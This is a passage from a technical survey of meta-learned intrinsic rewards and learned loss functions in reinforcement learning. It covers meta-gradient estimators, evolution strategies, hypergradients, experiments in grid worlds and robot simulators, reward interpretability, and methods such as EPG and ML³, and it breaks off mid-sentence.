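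The sum over earlier batches is the *sampling correction*. Without it, the outer loop ignores the reward's effect on the early experience, so a reward gets no credit for leading the agent to explore and find useful data. A single update from fixed parameters needs no correction because $D_0$ is zero.

*An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) tested the correction on simple lever-pulling problems in which the outer loop learned one step size for early training and another for late training. The outer loop settled on the best values with the correction but moved away from them without it. However, the full corrected gradient had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than that of an uncorrected gradient through one update, partly because the uncorrected gradient was about ten times too small.

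A larger inner batch makes the correction noisier, although it makes ordinary policy gradients more precise. The correction sums the score functions of every episode in the batch and multiplies the sum by one later return, so each extra episode adds noise. *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2021) proved that the variance of unbiased estimates grows in proportion to the batch size $N$. It also analysed a family of biased estimates whose bias shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ and whose variance shrinks as $1/N$. Most earlier implementations used some version of this family, apparently by accident.

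Liu and colleagues identified two further sources of bias. The first arises because the agent updates on random samples. The outer gradient is a nonlinear function of the agent's parameters, so its average over many noisy agents differs from its value at the average agent. Their bound on this error falls with the square root of the batch size but can grow exponentially with the number of updates. The second source is the way the Hessian is estimated. When they learned a table of rewards in small random environments, the gradient from standard automatic differentiation agreed well with the exact gradient after one update but poorly after five. The gradient from an alternative Hessian estimate still agreed fairly well after five.

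Vuorio and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the Hessian, and show that the estimates proposed to correct it add bias. The two groups disagree because they define the true gradient differently. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent makes the *expected* update, averaged over all the experience it might have collected. The Hessian must then include the effect of a policy change on that experience. Vuorio and colleagues consider the update the agent makes on its actual sample. Automatic differentiation gives the correct Hessian for that update, and the sampling correction accounts separately for the change in experience. Real agents update on samples, so Vuorio and colleagues' definition fits them better. With large batches, the sampled update approaches the expected one, and the difference matters less.

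Liu and colleagues also found that their alternative estimate substantially improved a three-update meta-gradient on Atari games. However, plain A2C sometimes outperformed the uncorrected three-update method, so part of the gain may only have offset harm caused by the longer window.

### Estimates from whole lifetimes

*Evolution strategies* avoid differentiating through the agent. The outer loop adds small random changes $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to the reward parameters, trains a fresh agent with each changed reward, and records its outer score $F$. The estimate is

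$$\nabla_\eta J\approx\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(\eta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

The update moves $\eta$ in the direction of the random changes that led to high scores. It needs no stored updates, Hessian or sampling correction, because each score already includes every effect of the reward on the agent's experience. It also avoids short-horizon bias if each agent trains for its whole lifetime. The random changes smooth the outer objective slightly, which removes some of its ruggedness but introduces a small bias. The main drawback is the amount of experience needed, since the number of lifetimes required grows in proportion to the number of reward parameters.

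In the lever experiments of Vuorio and colleagues, evolution strategies had lower variance than the full corrected meta-gradient, and this advantage should grow with longer lifetimes. Evolution strategies did worse in a grid world where two objects swapped rewards every 6,400 steps and the outer loop trained a small network to control how randomly the agent acted. They learned quickly there but then drifted away from good settings. For truncated meta-gradients, window length mattered most. The sampling correction helped with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that no estimator they tried was good enough to train complex learned components.

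A different approach treats the reward function as a second reinforcement learning agent. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, used a recurrent network that reads the inner agent's history and outputs a probability distribution over the next reward $\rho_t$. The inner agent trains on a reward drawn from it. The outer loop can then use the ordinary policy gradient, with rewards in place of actions:

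$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^{\text{life}}_t\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\eta(\rho_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, and $A^{\text{life}}_t$ estimates how much better than expected the rest of the lifetime went after that reward. The expectation comes from a learned value function for the remaining lifetime. The outer loop treats the inner agent's updates as part of the environment, so it needs no derivatives through them and the inner agent can use any learning algorithm.

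Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, with PPO as the inner agent and lifetimes of 4,000 training steps. Under their settings, PPO takes 2,048 small gradient steps per lifetime, and a full meta-gradient would have to pass through all of them. The outer objective used detailed rewards for progress, but the reward network received only a signal for success or failure, so it could later work on tasks without detailed rewards, as with the robot chef.

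On three tasks (reaching a position, closing a door and pressing a button), agents succeeded more often with the learned reward than with the hand-written detailed reward. Agents that trained on the success signal alone made almost no progress. The learned reward worked equally well for new goal or object positions. In another experiment, the reward was learned on ten kinds of task and tested on five others. It still helped, but success rates were considerably lower.

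These gains required many training lifetimes. Each outer update used 30 lifetimes and 180,000 steps of experience, including 2,000 steps per lifetime that the policy did not train on. The comparison does not count the experience used for these updates. The gradient is also likely to be noisier than a meta-gradient, because the outer loop estimates by trial and error how a reward affects learning, whereas a meta-gradient calculates it. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not compare their method with meta-gradients or evolution strategies, so the experiments do not show which method uses experience most efficiently.

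### EXPLORS and agents without a policy gradient

Black-box methods work with any inner agent but need many lifetimes. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rati Devidze presents EXPLORS, which also works with any inner agent but learns the reward within one lifetime. EXPLORS computes the meta-gradient for a simple imaginary learner and uses the result to train the real agent's reward.

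The imaginary learner is the simple one with a separate parameter for each action in each state. Its meta-gradient raises the learned reward for actions with a positive objective advantage. The policy gradient for each parameter is the action's frequency times its advantage, so the derivatives of the policy disappear from the meta-gradient. The meta-gradient then depends only on the agent's action probabilities, its recorded episodes and a value network for the objective reward. A Q-learning agent, which learns the values of actions and has no policy network to differentiate, can provide all of these.

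EXPLORS makes several approximations. It evaluates the objective return at the old policy instead of the updated one, ignores how often the agent visits each state, and counts only immediate rewards in the imaginary learner's update. The largest approximation is the imaginary learner itself, because updating a real neural network on one state also changes its behaviour in others. Like LIRPG, EXPLORS looks only one update ahead, so in the key example it would lower the reward for taking the key.

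The exploration bonus in EXPLORS partly compensates for this, since it can lead the agent to try the door. Devidze analyses the benefit by proving bounds for a simplified learner in a corridor with a reward only at the right end and an empty dead end on the left. When each end is 20 steps from the start, the learner needs at least 524,288 steps on average to learn the optimal policy, either with no additional reward or with the learned reward alone. With the bonus alone it needs 840 steps, and with both at most 42. The learned reward contributes nothing until the agent first reaches the goal, after which it stops the bonus from drawing the agent back to the dead end. Devidze also tested EXPLORS on a corridor with both policy-gradient and Q-learning agents.

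### Differentiating at the inner optimum

If the inner agent trains to an optimum $\theta^*$, the outer loop can ignore the path it took there. At the optimum, the gradient of the training objective $J^{\text{in}}$ is zero, and it has to stay zero when the reward changes slightly. *Implicit differentiation* turns this condition into a formula for how the optimum moves:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta}=-\Big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J^{\text{in}}\Big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\eta}J^{\text{in}}$$

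The resulting derivative of the outer objective is called a *hypergradient*. Computing it requires the inverse of the Hessian but no training history. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) calculate that the Hessian for a fairly small agent of 2.6 million parameters has about seven trillion entries. Approximate methods avoid storing the Hessian but still require repeated passes through the agent's network.

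Implicit differentiation also can't optimize a reward for faster learning, which is one of the main reasons to learn a reward. Its hypergradient accounts only for the reward's effect on the agent's final policy. Potential-based shaping can make an agent learn much faster, but it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the hypergradient for the shaping term is zero.

*Penalty methods* avoid second derivatives by comparing two agents. One maximises the learned reward alone and reaches $\theta^*$. The other maximises $J^{\text{in}}+\sigma J^{\text{obj}}$, which adds a small weight $\sigma$ on the objective reward, and reaches $\theta_\sigma$. The outer gradient is then approximately

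$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\nabla_\eta J^{\text{in}}(\theta_\sigma,\eta)-\nabla_\eta J^{\text{in}}(\theta^*,\eta)\Big]$$

This raises the learned reward for whatever the second agent does more often. A large $\sigma$ makes the approximation inaccurate, while a small $\sigma$ makes the estimate noisy because it divides a small, noisy difference by a small number. With $B$ samples, the approximation error is proportional to $\sigma$ and the variance to $1/(\sigma^2B)$.

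Saxena and colleagues avoid both the Hessian and this trade-off. Their inner agent receives a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature $\tau$, so its optimal policy satisfies $\log\pi(a|s)=(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau$, where $Q$ and $V$ are the values of the action and the state. The derivative of the policy with respect to the reward therefore depends only on the derivatives of $Q$ and $V$. As in PGRD's planning tree, these are discounted sums of the reward's gradient, so the algorithm can learn them the same way it learns ordinary values.

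They prove that, after $T$ reward updates, the average squared size of the outer gradient is at most

$$O(\epsilon)+O(\epsilon_{\text{value}})+O(\epsilon_{\text{policy}})$$

The number of reward updates needed grows as $1/\epsilon$ and the number of samples roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. The best earlier penalty method needs about $1/\epsilon^3$ samples, so making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many samples with that method and 100 times as many with the new one. More data does not reduce the other two terms, which come from the limits of the value and policy networks. A small gradient means only that the reward has reached a flat point of the outer objective, which may be far from the best reward.

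The proof makes some assumptions that deep reinforcement learning agents generally do not meet:

- *The inner objective has no poor resting points.* Saxena and colleagues assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only when the return is close to the best possible. An agent that has settled on berries at 0.3 cannot improve through any small change, even though opening the door would bring 1.
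- *The Hessian at the chosen optimum is invertible.* This allows several separate optima but no flat directions. In a network with standard ReLU units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged, so every optimum lies along a flat ridge.
- *Log-probabilities stay within fixed bounds.* This rules out policies that become almost certain of one action, as well as the unbounded Gaussian policies common in robot control.

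The algorithm can still work when its assumptions fail. On two simulated tasks, a walking robot and a running cheetah, Saxena and colleagues' method earned more reward than the earlier penalty method over five runs each. The outer objective was to predict which of two stretches of behaviour a scripted judge would prefer, so these tests do not show how well the method learns a reward that speeds up training on a known objective.

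## What rewards learned over many lifetimes encode

LIRPG's reward network changes along with the one agent it trains, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge the network holds by itself. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues instead started every lifetime with a random policy and a newly drawn task, and passed only the reward function from one lifetime to the next. If later agents learn faster, the knowledge that helps them must be in the reward.

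### A reward with a memory

A *recurrent* neural network, which keeps an internal memory as it processes a sequence, computes the learned reward $r_\eta(\tau_t)$ from the lifetime history $\tau_t$ of states, actions, objective rewards and episode endings so far. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next. The agent's policy network has no such memory. The policy trains by policy gradient on the learned reward alone and maximises only the return of the current episode, so only the learned reward can lead the agent to sacrifice one episode for the sake of later ones.

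The outer objective is the expected objective return over a whole lifetime of $T$ steps:

$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim\Theta,\;\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r^{\text{obj}}_{t+1}\Big]\Big]$$

Here $\Theta$ is the distribution of random starting policies and $p(\mathcal{T})$ is the task distribution. Zheng and colleagues truncated the meta-gradient after five policy updates and relied on their learned value function for the rest of the lifetime. In one of their worlds, Empty Rooms, five updates cover 40 steps, less than half of an unsuccessful episode, so most of the credit for exploration there has to come through the value function.

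### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues designed four small worlds, each with different knowledge for the reward to capture.

| World | What each agent must find out | What holds in every lifetime | Episodes per lifetime | Step limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Where the invisible goal is | There is one goal, and it does not move | 200 | 100 |
| Random ABC | What objects A, B and C are worth | The range of each object's value | 50 | 10 |
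| Key-Box | What boxes A, B and C are worth | The ranges, and that boxes open only with the key | 5,000 | 100 |
| Non-stationary ABC | Which of A and C is currently worth 1 | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | 10 |

The reward network's weights can store what is true in every lifetime, while its memory has to track what the current agent has found out. After training each reward, the researchers froze it, used it to train new agents and averaged the results over 30 random seeds.

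In *Empty Rooms*, the agent starts in one of four connected rooms, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, then led them straight back to it in later episodes. Agents learned faster this way than with the objective reward or with a bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus, and another for surprising observations, also encouraged exploration but kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal. Neither bonus encodes that there is only one goal.

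In *Random ABC*, the values of A, B and C are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, −0.5 to 0, and 0 to 0.5, respectively, and stay fixed throughout a lifetime. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average, and one that always goes to A earns 0. If C is worth $c$, the better of A and C is worth $(1+c)^2/4$ on average, or about 0.396 when averaged over $c$. Ignoring the discount, an agent that tries A, then C, and then keeps to the better one earns about 19.2 over 50 episodes, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C.

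The learned reward produced nearly this strategy. In one lifetime the researchers plotted, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The reward discouraged B throughout. It favoured A in the first episode. In the second, it favoured C if the agent had already tried A, and A if the agent had tried C. From the third episode on, it favoured A.

*Key-Box* adds a key that the agent must pick up before it can open a box. The key gives no objective reward, and all the objects move to random places before each episode, which gives more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the objective reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best exploration strategy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward captures a causal relationship between the key and the boxes. A bonus for picking up the key could also explain the result, since the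 key was necessary in every training lifetime.

In *Non-stationary ABC*, the learned reward helped agents recover quickly after each swap. A few episodes before a swap, it turned negative for the object that was still best. This made the agent's choices more random, so the agent had less to unlearn when the values changed. The swaps came at the same times in every lifetime, so the experiment shows that a reward can store a schedule, but not whether it could prepare an agent for changes at irregular times.

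In these comparisons, the agents trained on the objective reward or a standard bonus started with no knowledge of the task distribution. The learned rewards came from 200,000 outer updates with 64 lifetimes running in parallel. In Empty Rooms, that is about 500 million steps of experience, while a single lifetime lasts at most 20,000 steps. The learning curves therefore show how much the stored knowledge helps a new agent, but they don't include the experience used to acquire it.

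### History and the lifetime objective

To test which parts of the design mattered, Zheng and colleagues removed two of them in turn. They first replaced the recurrent reward network with one that received only the current time step, and performance fell in all four worlds. Without memory, the network has no record of which rooms the agent has visited or whether it has already tried object A.

*Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) reports a similar result for meta-learned training settings. When the outer loop could base those settings on information about the agent's situation, they adapted quickly after the environment changed. Without that information, meta-gradients had little or no consistent advantage over fixed settings in fast-changing environments.

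The other change was to maximise the return of each episode instead of the whole lifetime. This made the reward worse in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC. Trying A for the first time earns 0 on average, whereas C earns 0.25, so an episode-based objective penalises trying A even though doing so would benefit all the later episodes. The lifetime objective made less difference in Empty Rooms, probably because finding the goal also raises the return of the current episode.

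### Transfer to other agents

Zheng and colleagues describe rewards as knowledge of "what" and policies as knowledge of "how". To test this distinction, they trained two policy-transfer methods on the same task distributions. RL² trains a recurrent policy that keeps its memory for the whole lifetime, so the policy itself learns how to explore. MAML learns initial policy weights that adapt to a new task after a few updates.

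When the agent's actions and learning algorithm stayed the same, RL² beat the learned reward, so the policy was the better place to store knowledge. RL²'s policy could already walk around the grid at the start of a lifetime, while an agent with the learned reward had to learn this from scratch. The learned reward eventually brought agents to about the same performance as RL², and it outperformed MAML. These comparisons are fairer than the one with agents trained on the objective reward, because RL² and MAML also had experience of many earlier lifetimes.

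The researchers then changed the agent in Random ABC in three ways. Some agents had their actions reversed, so that the command for left moved them right and the command for up moved them down. Others had four extra diagonal moves. A third group learned by Q-learning, although the reward had come from training actor-critic agents, the family that includes A2C. The learned reward helped all three groups. RL² and MAML performed poorly with reversed actions, and their policies could not be used with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

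Zheng and colleagues say this transfer happens because the learned reward responds to changes of state rather than to the actions that cause them. By contrast, Sorg's reward that lists the right action for every state would send an agent with reversed controls the wrong way.

The three tests are not equally demanding. A randomly initialised policy has no preference between the commands for left and right. If the reward ignores actions, swapping the commands only changes their labels, and the new agent should learn exactly as well as the old one. The reversed-action test therefore checks whether the reward depends on actions, but it does not pose a new learning problem. It also puts RL² at a disadvantage, because RL² was never trained with reversed controls and could probably have learned to detect them if some training lifetimes had included them. The tests with diagonal moves and Q-learning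 are better evidence because they change how an agent learns, although the objects, the grid and the task distribution stayed the same.

Work on inverse reinforcement learning suggests that such transfer has limits. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that a reward that stays correct however the effects of actions change must depend only on the state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of methods, a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment may have the wrong optimal policies when actions have different effects. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) shows that, in practice, a transferable reward is hard to infer from a single task, even when the reward is for something as simple as moving a robot arm at a set speed.

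Varied training conditions can help a learned reward transfer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations from two experts can be enough for full transfer if their actions have sufficiently different effects. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing the most informative training conditions. These theorems do not apply directly to a reward that has memory and was trained by an outer loop on an objective score. But an outer objective that scores only behaviour leaves the same ambiguity about the reward, as it did for PGRD.

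### A goal or a teacher

The division between "what" and "how" does not fully describe these rewards. In Random ABC, the objective reward already gives what the designer wants, which is the value of each object. The learned reward adds an order in which to try the objects and a rule for when to stop, and it rewards the same visit differently depending on what the agent has done before. In Non-stationary ABC, it even penalises the agent for choosing the best object, so someone who read it as a description of the designer's wishes would conclude that the designer disliked that object. In these respects, the learned reward gives the agent whatever signal will improve its later behaviour.

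Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *How Should an Agent Practice?*, show how the best reward signal depends on the learner. Their agent alternates between matches, which count towards its objective reward, and practice episodes, in which it trains only on a learned reward. In a corridor of eight cells, the agent starts at the left end with a piece of trash and earns 1 for taking it to a bin at the right end. It can then go back for more. The researchers paused the agent's learning at two points and let the practice reward settle each time.

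At the first match, the practice reward was higher towards the right, whether or not the agent was carrying trash. An agent that follows it learns to reach the bin. After 200 matches, the agent could reliably reach the bin, and the practice reward was highest at the left end without trash. To get there, the agent has to empty its load into the bin and walk back, the skill it still lacked. The task and the objective reward were the same both times, so the difference in the practice reward must come from the learner.

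In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla design rewards around this dependence. They score a candidate reward by how much it would improve the agent's current policy, and choose a new reward as the policy changes. Pappalardo and colleagues' reward network can adapt its signal to the learner more directly than Zheng and colleagues' can, because its inputs include the probability that the agent's policy gave to the action the agent took. This may also tie the reward more closely to one kind of agent.

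A theory of such rewards comes from Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*. They treat the agent's history as part of its state, so that learning about the environment counts as moving to a better state. Let $V^*(s,h)$ be the return that the best possible learner expects from state $s$ after history $h$, and let $h_0$ be the history at the start. Then

$$V^*(s,h)=\underbrace{V^*(s,h)-V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

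The value of information is the part of a state's value that comes from what the agent has learned. The value of opportunity is what the state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. The reward for visiting new rooms in Empty Rooms signals the value of information. The reward for holding the key in Key-Box signals the value of opportunity, since the key is useful even before the agent knows what any box is worth.

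Lidayan and colleagues also extend potential-based shaping to rewards that depend on the learner's history. If the designer gives each history a potential $\phi(h)$ and adds $\gamma\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$ to the objective reward, the best learning algorithm for the original task is also the best for the shaped task. The rewards of Zheng and colleagues have no such guarantee, so a more capable learner might increase its learned reward at the expense of the objective reward.

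### Reading the contents of a reward

Zheng and colleagues interpreted their rewards by plotting them along agents' paths. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same method to battles in the video game StarCraft, where one unit's learned reward drops sharply as enemies kill it. Such plots show a reward's values in the situations an agent encounters, but several rules can fit the same plot.

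Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict the true reward in a small grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block. The goal lies in one of two corners, and the agent covers it on arrival. The network's predictions were accurate, but a map of the pixels that influenced them suggested that it predicted a reward when no goal was visible, whether or not the agent had reached one. Tests on made-up scenes that never occur in the game confirmed this. With no goal anywhere, the network predicted a reward close to 1. With a goal in each corner and the agent on one of them, it predicted about 0.

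Agents trained on this reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new version of the grid with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because agents would head for that object. These networks learned from examples of the true reward, which is easier than meta-learning a reward, where the only feedback comes indirectly through an agent's performance. Researchers could test the reward from Empty Rooms in a similar way by giving it an invented history in which the goal disappears after the agent's first visit.

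In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one and then plot it. This often makes the reward much easier to understand. However, the conversion could remove the part of a reward that helps an agent learn. For example, choosing the simplest reward with the same optimal policy may discard potential-based shaping and so make learning slower.

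Another approach is to learn the reward in a readable form from the start. Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, used evolutionary search to build rewards from simple arithmetic and logical operations. One of their rewards, for a game in which a helicopter avoids obstacles, has only 22 operations, compared with 5,634 parameters in a standard neural-network bonus. Even so, Sheikh and colleagues say they cannot claim to understand it. It includes the tangent of the cosine of the distance to the next obstacle, and uses the number that encodes the agent's action in several places. Changing how the game numbers its actions would change the reward, so a short formula does not guarantee transfer either.

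*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that restricting a reward to a readable form, such as a decision tree, can reduce performance, and proposes explaining unrestricted rewards by comparing alternative courses of behaviour. In very small worlds, a designer can avoid this problem by testing every combination of a few meaningful weights. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this with 312,130 candidate rewards for a foraging agent, evaluating each over 300 lifetimes.

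### Larger tasks

Zheng and colleagues describe their experiments as proofs of concept, and later researchers have extended parts of them. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learned rewards transfer between learning algorithms outside grid worlds. They used evolution strategies to learn rewards that minimise the training an agent needs to solve a task, then gave these rewards to agents with a different algorithm. The tasks included balancing a pole, driving a car out of a valley and making a simulated cheetah run. For the last two, they learned the rewards by training agents with the algorithm TD3, then gave the rewards to agents that used PPO.

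The learned rewards helped the new agents learn faster or improved their final performance. In two of the four environments, however, some types of reward first led the new agents to a good policy and then made it worse. Ferreira and colleagues could not explain this and suggest stopping training early. The types that transferred well all add a learned term to the objective reward, so the objective may have prevented this decline. Varying the original agents' settings while learning the reward brought no improvement. Each reward was used for only one task, so these experiments do not test whether a reward can store knowledge about a distribution of tasks.

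Pappalardo and colleagues' robot-arm experiments do test this, and their reward was considerably less effective on new kinds of task, even though some involved familiar objects. Training included opening a door and closing a drawer, and testing included closing a door and opening a drawer. The short lifetimes in these experiments also left little room for the long-term strategies that Zheng and colleagues found.

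Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues (2021) moved to three-dimensional navigation in DeepMind Lab in *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals*. Their agent has a manager that chooses among several *options*, which are skills that last for many steps. Meta-gradients train a separate reward for each option so that the resulting skills are useful across many tasks. In a preliminary test in a four-room grid, the training goals were in only three rooms. Three of the four learned options led into those rooms, one to each, and the fourth was redundant. The rewards had therefore captured where goals tend to be, much as in Empty Rooms.

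In both the grid and DeepMind Lab, the options helped a new manager learn unseen tasks faster than options from two earlier methods did. But Veeriah and colleagues transferred the finished option policies, not the rewards. Their results support learned rewards as a way to discover useful skills, without showing that a new agent could relearn those skills from the rewards, as agents had to do in Zheng and colleagues' grid worlds.

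## Learned loss functions

The agents of Zheng and colleagues turned their learned reward into behaviour through a standard algorithm, such as the policy gradient or Q-learning. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups of researchers had the outer loop learn a neural-network loss $L_\eta$ instead, so that the agent's update became

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\pi_\theta,\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a stretch of the agent's recent experience. A learned loss can change a policy in ways that no reward can, but it is harder to interpret. Of the three losses, the one with the least information about the agent's surroundings worked on the widest range of tasks.

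### One update that no reward can produce

Under the ordinary policy gradient, an agent that takes action $a_t$ changes its parameters by a multiple of $G_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$. The reward affects only the scalar $G_t$, so it can change the length of the step or reverse its direction, but the action taken has already fixed the line along which the parameters move.

Suppose an agent has three levers, A, B and C, and chooses each with probability 1/3. Its parameters are one preference per lever, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The agent pulls A. The score function is then $+2/3$ for A and $-1/3$ for each of B and C, so B and C remain equally likely whatever reward the agent receives. Now suppose the agent's loss after pulling A is $-\log\pi(B)$. One gradient step of size 1 changes the preferences for A, B and C by $-1/3$, $+2/3$ and $-1/3$. The probability of B rises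 to 0.58, and the other two each fall to 0.21.

This loss directs the agent towards an action it has not yet tried. A reward of 3 for pulling B would produce the same update on average, but only through the pulls in which the agent happened to choose B. The learned reward in Random ABC had the same limitation, since it could favour an untried object only by rewarding the agent after it reached that object. A loss can also change how random the policy is, or make large updates at one stage of training and small ones at another. A reward that depends on history can do some of this by changing its scale, but it cannot set the direction of the update.

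The drawback of this freedom is that the loss no longer describes the agent's goal. A reward ranks outcomes, and an agent that trains on it shifts towards experience with more reward. An agent with a learned loss takes its experience as given and adjusts its policy to lower the loss on it. Adding 100 to the reward for A would soon have the agent pulling little else, whereas adding 100 to the loss after every pull of A would leave all the updates unchanged, because a constant has no gradient. A designer generally has to train an agent with a learned loss to find out what behaviour it leads to.

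### Evolved Policy Gradients

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a very flexible loss function. The method, EPG, stores the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps. A convolutional network summarises this window, and a second small network combines the summary with the current observation, the action, a flag for the end of an episode and the policy's full output distribution to produce a loss for each step. The loss also has a small memory, a layer of numbers that the loss's own gradient adjusts during training, so it can retain information from steps that are no longer in the window. The agent updates its policy every 32 to 128 steps.

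The outer loop uses evolution strategies, trying 64 random variations of the loss at a time. It trains four new agents with each variation, on four randomly drawn tasks, so that a poor loss is less likely to score well because its tasks were easy. Each variation's score is the average return of its agents at the end of training, which avoids short-horizon bias. Since an agent learns nothing from a random loss, Houthooft and colleagues began with the PPO loss and gradually replaced it with the learned one over the first 500 of 5,000 outer updates.

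The tasks were simulated robots with varying bodies or goals. The table follows the appendix of the preprint, *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018).

| Robot | What varies between tasks | Steps per lifetime | What tells the loss about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Gravity, friction, mass, limb thickness | 8,192 | Observations only |
| Walker | The same | 32,768 | Observations only |
| Reacher (arm) | Lengths of the arm's links | 65,536 | Observations, including the target |
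| Fetch (arm) | Position of the target | 8,192 | Observations, including the target |
| Hopper and HalfCheetah, two directions | Whether moving forwards or backwards earns reward | 8,192 | The reward |
| Ant | Position of the target | 16,384 | The reward, which is speed towards the target |

Agents with the learned loss learned faster than PPO and reached higher returns on all of these tasks. On the first four, PPO received the objective reward and the learned loss did not. The learned loss did not need this reward because the objective was either the same in every task, such as hopping forwards, or visible in the observations, such as a target's position. As a NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of *Evolved Policy Gradients* suggested, the reward may simply be encoded in the loss's parameters. In that case, a designer who later wanted the robot to hop backwards would have to evolve a new loss.

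The comparison with PPO favours EPG in two ways. Houthooft and colleagues tuned PPO only moderately, and they acknowledge that such methods struggle with the small batches used here. The learning curves also exclude the steps used to evolve the loss. For the Reacher, evolving the loss took about 50 billion steps (about 196 million for each of 256 parallel workers), while training an agent with it takes 65,536 steps.

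In the two-direction tasks, the learned loss led agents to explore. PPO agents mostly stagnated, while agents with the learned loss tried hopping one way, then turned round if the other way gave more reward. With HalfCheetah, the updates grew as the agent sped up in one direction, and if the direction was wrong, a sudden large update turned it round. RL², the recurrent policy that keeps its memory for a whole lifetime, solved this task almost at once, but EPG and MAML caught up after about 8,000 steps.

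### Goals outside the training range

RL² lost its advantage when the goals changed. Houthooft and colleagues used Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG) to evolve a loss for a simulated ant with targets only on its right, then tested it with targets on its left. New agents trained with this loss quickly learned to walk left. The RL² agent kept walking right, but more slowly. The MAML agent also went right after one policy update. After ten updates, each using 8,000 steps of experience, it had made some progress but was still learning far more slowly than the EPG agents.

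The test is less demanding than it may sound, partly because the loss still received the reward, which signaled whether the ant was approaching the target. (According to one sentence in the preprint, the loss also received the target's location, but the appendix contradicts this and the published version omits it.) The ant also started each task facing a random direction, according to the appendix, so agents had probably learned to walk in many directions relative to their bodies while the loss was evolving. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the experiment does not show how far the goals can move before the loss fails.

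The preprint reports two other tests of transfer. In the first, policies with different numbers of layers and units still learned to walk, though less well than policies with the architecture used to evolve the loss. In the second, which tested longer training, a loss evolved over lifetimes of 128 updates made agents worse when training continued past that point, and eventually their performance collapsed. Houthooft and colleagues solved this by starting each agent from a policy that an earlier agent had learned while the loss was evolving. With the resulting loss, new agents kept learning for up to 1,536 updates.

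Houthooft and colleagues acknowledge that a loss evolved for the ant is unlikely to help with a task as different as Space Invaders, whereas the PPO loss works for both robots and Atari games.

### ML³

Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, replaced evolution with a meta-gradient. Their method, ML³, updates the policy once with the learned loss, runs the new policy to collect fresh episodes, and differentiates its objective return through the update:

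$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{obj}}(\theta')=-\alpha\Big(\frac{\partial^2 L_\eta}{\partial\theta\,\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{obj}}(\theta')$$

This is the chain rule from LIRPG, with the loss in place of the reward. ML³ can also differentiate through several policy updates, but adjusting the loss after each update worked better in practice.

The loss is a network with two hidden layers of 40 units. Its inputs are the state, the action, the probability the policy assigned to that action, and task information such as the goal position. The listed inputs don't include the objective reward, although the pseudocode passes it to the update step. Even without it, a loss that receives the robot's position and the goal can compute most of the reward in these tasks, because the reward depends mainly on the distance between them.

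With these inputs, ML³ has less freedom than it appears to have. The policy parameters affect the loss only through the probability of the action taken, so

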